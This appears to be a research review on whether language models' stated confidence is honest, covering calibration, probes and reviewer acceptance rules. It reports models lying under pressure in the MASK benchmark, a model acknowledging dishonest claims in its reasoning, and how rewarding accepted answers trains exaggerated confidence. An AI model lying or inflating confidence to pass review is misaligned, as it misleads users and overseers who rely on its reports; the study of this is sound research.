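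*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) objects that output probabilities belong to tokens, whereas beliefs concern propositions. A model can agree with a claim by writing "Yes", "Correct" or "Indeed", so the probability of "Yes" alone isn't its degree of belief. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative replies would help, but the result would still depend on how the question is asked. A model might give A a probability of 0.62 when choosing between A and B, but give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether A is correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin designed their correction for a version of this problem, in which a model says yes to several incompatible answers.

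A second candidate for the model's belief is the output of a probe trained to predict correctness. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so one could argue that the model's belief is whichever internal signal best separates right answers from wrong ones. But researchers train the probe on graded answers, and it may find information that the network never uses, just as a doctor can detect a disease in a patient's blood when the patient has no beliefs about it.

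A probe trained on the truth also has trouble with firmly held false beliefs. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit factual errors, which also makes them more honest about other things. In one test, the researchers used questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When they trained the model to call that answer false and the correct one true, most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared. When they trained it to call its usual answer true and the correct one false, much of the gain returned. For this kind of training, the model's usual answer matters more than the truth.

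The argument for treating the state that governs commitment as the model's belief is that beliefs guide action. A person who believes a bridge is safe will walk across it, and this state similarly determines whether a model gives or withholds its answer. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts this choice better than it predicts correctness. If commitment is belief, the 95% could sincerely express the model's readiness to stand by A. However, readiness also depends on how harmful an error would be. A doctor may treat a patient for a dangerous infection that has only a 30% chance of being present, without believing that the patient has it.

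A belief should stay roughly the same when the wording or the stakes change, and it should guide more than one kind of behaviour. Nobody has shown that any of these three quantities meets both conditions in general. A model may have no settled belief about A, in which case its stated 95% could be inaccurate and ungrounded but not insincere.

Questions can also be ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent whose beliefs come in degrees can take a question about a fact as asking either which value it believes or how much credence it gives each possible value. An honest answer to one may not be an honest answer to the other.

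### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a model's answer as a belief only if its replies are consistent. They ask about a fact three times in neutral wording and add two related questions if the fact is yes-or-no. Another prompt then pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The benchmark counts a lie only if the model had a consistent belief and contradicts it. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth.

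Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its admissions matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. One limitation is that the researchers build the intent to mislead into the scenarios without checking that the model has it.

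MASK tests plain statements, not degrees of confidence. If the model in the example sampled its answers independently, all three neutral replies would agree only 29% of the time, so the benchmark would usually assign it no belief. A version for confidence could compare the number the model gives when asked neutrally with the number it gives in a setting that rewards sounding sure, such as a sales pitch. A rise from 60% to 95% for the same answer would be good evidence of insincerity, but a report of 95% in both settings would not be.

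Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) avoid the question of belief in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. They tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the model's training, obscure facts and documents with the answer removed. They measured how often a model declined or hedged, how often it avoided stating a falsehood without qualification, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy when it did answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged on 86% of the questions and scored 0.58 for calibration, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on 28% and scored 0.63. Across the 14 models, how often a model declined or hedged was not reliably related to its calibration, but the sample is too small to rule out a relationship.

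Şenol and colleagues also found that a confidence figure may not refer to the answer. They told models to report zero confidence after declining to answer, but the median model did so in only 35.6% of cases. When Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet didn't comply, they mostly reported high confidence, such as 95% to 98%, which plausibly referred to the decision to decline.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a stated confidence honest. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines honest confidence as the model's expected accuracy over all the answers it might give to the question. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias call confidence faithful if it reflects how likely the model is to give the same answer again. If nine out of ten samples contain the same wrong answer and one is right, the model should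 state 10% confidence under the first definition and about 90% under the second. Ren and colleagues criticize other benchmarks for measuring accuracy under the name of honesty, and the first definition comes close to doing the same.

Reading a model's reasoning may help reveal insincerity, but a statement can match the reasoning and still be dishonest. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, the conclusions in the model's reasoning matched its statements in about 98% of tasks, yet its honesty score was only 44.8%. In most cases, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the request might lead to a dishonest claim. Prompting it to reason through four set stages raised the score to 56.8%.

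### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version had separate entries for "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty", both at levels that count as defaults. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

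Separate entries make sense because a model can leave out its uncertainty without stating anything it believes to be false. But if an instruction can turn off the default of hedging, a reviewer who hasn't seen the instructions can't tell whether an unhedged answer reflects confidence or a request to sound confident.

### Is it a failure of skill or of honesty?

On one view, a mismatch is a failure of skill. Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it. A model that has never learned to connect its internal signal to the confidence it states has no accurate report to withhold. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even asking for the internal probabilities didn't help. Yona and colleagues cite work in which training taught models to confess deliberate safety violations but not factual errors. They suggest that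 a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

Yona and colleagues nevertheless call faithful uncertainty "a form of honesty". Their best argument is that it only requires the model to report on its own state. A model may be unable to know whether an answer is true, but its tendency to give conflicting answers is a fact about itself. Users also treat "95%" as testimony. A surveyor who wrote "95% sure" on every report without looking at the house would be dishonest, even if no report contradicted anything the surveyor believed.

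The surveyor could have looked, and the comparison is persuasive only if the model could have too. That is an empirical question, and so far the evidence from ordinary questions fits a lack of skill better than dishonesty. The inflated numbers appear when nothing in the prompt rewards exaggeration, and training reduces them. But a company that knows the number is uninformative and displays it anyway misleads its users, whether or not the model is being dishonest.

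The distinction also affects how an overseer should respond. If the model is just bad at reporting its confidence, the overseer can measure how often its "95%" answers are right and adjust its stated confidence to match. If the model exaggerates when it has something to gain, an adjustment learned from neutral questions will fail in those cases, which matter most.

### One acceptance rule and three kinds of report

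In a hypothetical example, a reviewer accepts every answer stated with at least 90% confidence and checks the rest by hand. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 have a 95% chance of being right, 400 have a 65% chance and 200 have a 30% chance. That makes 700 right answers and 300 errors.

A calibrated model could state exactly those percentages. A second model states 95% for every answer. A third states 95% for the 400 answers it is willing to stand by and 50% for the rest. Its willingness is only loosely related to correctness, so the 400 include 200 answers from the first group, 140 from the second and 60 from the third. Within each group, willingness is unrelated to which answers are right.

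| Stated confidence | Answers accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with three levels | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Uniformly high | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Follows willingness to commit | 400 | 101 | 25% |

The first and third models give the reviewer the same amount of work, but the third lets through about five times as many errors. Recalibrating its reports wouldn't solve this. The answers it reports with 95% confidence are right about 75% of the time, so relabelling them accurately would put them all below the cut-off, and the reviewer would have to check everything.

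Even with the good report in this example, which has an AUROC of 0.80, the reviewer still has to check 320 of the 700 right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model had to give up 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to give up about 28%.

Some confidence reports could make the rule worse than accepting answers at random. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compared correct factual answers with fabrications from four model families and found AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, meaning the fabrications tended to receive higher confidence. The correct answers and the fabrications came from different kinds of question, so this result doesn't contradict the studies that found AUROCs above 0.5 within a single set of questions. But a reviewer may well face a mixture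 of both kinds.

### What else could the reviewer use?

| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few more tokens | Often nearly constant, and sensitive to the wording of the request |
| Answer probability | Token log-probabilities | Almost none beyond the answer | Close to 1 once the reasoning has named the answer |
| Repeated sampling | The model's text from several runs | Often five to ten times that of one answer, plus comparing meanings | Misses errors that recur in every run |
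| Probe | Activations, and graded answers for training | Low per answer once trained | Often transfers poorly to new kinds of question |

A customer of a commercial model may see only its text, and so can gauge its confidence only by asking for it or by sampling repeatedly. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these two methods on 100 trivia questions with two families of models. After the researchers corrected errors in the answer key, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The two models made only nine and eight errors, so the exact figures could easily change with different questions. All the samples gave the same wrong answer in four of the nine errors and two of the eight. Combining the two signals in fixed proportions did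 not reliably help.

In the same study, Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, and the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A reviewer using that threshold on 1,000 answers would decide differently on 40 to 90 of them because of the wording alone. Averaging the reports from several wordings would probably reduce the problem, though it would take a little more computation.

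Developers have all four signals. Yona and colleagues doubt that a better probe would solve the problem, because some errors come with high internal confidence and there may be no single direction in the activations that represents truth for every obscure fact. They acknowledge the opposing view that the activations contain the information and current probes are too crude to find it. In either case, developers can check stated confidence against a probe and look more closely at answers where the two disagree.

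### Why rewarding the report isn't enough

Training on the Brier penalty can make stated confidence more accurate without basing it on the internal decision variable, as with the model that learned only its success rates in geography and chemistry. Yona and colleagues warn that models may learn simple rules like this and sound as if they are reporting their uncertainty when they are not.

The difference appears when a visible cue in the question no longer matches the model's knowledge. Suppose one model bases its stated confidence on an internal signal, and another has learned to report 60% whenever a question mentions someone obscure. If a developer then trains both on thousands of biographies of obscure people, the first model's stated confidence should rise with its knowledge, while the second model's stays at 60%. Fixed training examples cause a related problem, because an "I don't know"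 that was correct when the developer wrote the example becomes false once the model has learned the fact.

Rewarding a model for each answer a reviewer accepts would train it to exaggerate its confidence. Under the 90% rule, the calibrated model gets 400 answers accepted, while the one that always reports high confidence gets 1,000. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive, but the report could still rely on a correlate of the internal state rather than the state itself (causal bypass).

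### How people and models act on confident words

Reviewers often read confidence as phrases rather than percentages. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took human interpretations of 115 such phrases from earlier research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second set of values to best predict which of GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right. People put "very likely" at 0.853, but the fitted value was 0.355. For "almost certain", the values were 0.92 and 0.677.

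The fitted values look more like positions on a coarse scale and shouldn't be taken as accuracy rates. They run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", and every listed value is a multiple of 1/31 to within rounding. Their order is more informative. "I think" ranks above "very likely" for GPT-4o, while people rank them the other way round.

When Duan and colleagues scored the phrases by how people understand them, the scores did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.41. These ratings show how people interpret the words in general, not how much they rely on them when a model uses them.

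Confident words can also affect the model that reads them. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let reasoning models either answer a question or call a tool for help. Just before a model finished reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", then let it continue. Everything before the inserted sentence was the same in both versions.

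Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was 53 to 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. But the changes were poorly targeted. A median of 42% of them made a model seek help on a question it gets wrong alone, or answer by itself a question it gets right alone. That is 2 points more than if the same number of changes had fallen on questions at random.

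Part of this result comes from the measure, since a model that always acted on the inserted sentence would do no better than chance. Acting on it can also be reasonable if the model's own expressions of doubt are usually reliable, because the model may not be able to detect that someone else inserted this one.

When no sentence was inserted, the models asked for help more often on questions they would have got wrong than on those they would have got right, in 17 of 18 experiments and by a median of 5.6 points. So they had some useful information about their own ability, but the inserted sentences often had a larger effect on what they did. The experiments didn't test sentences the models had written themselves. If those have the same effect, an ungrounded expression of confidence could stop a model from asking for help before any reviewer sees its answer.
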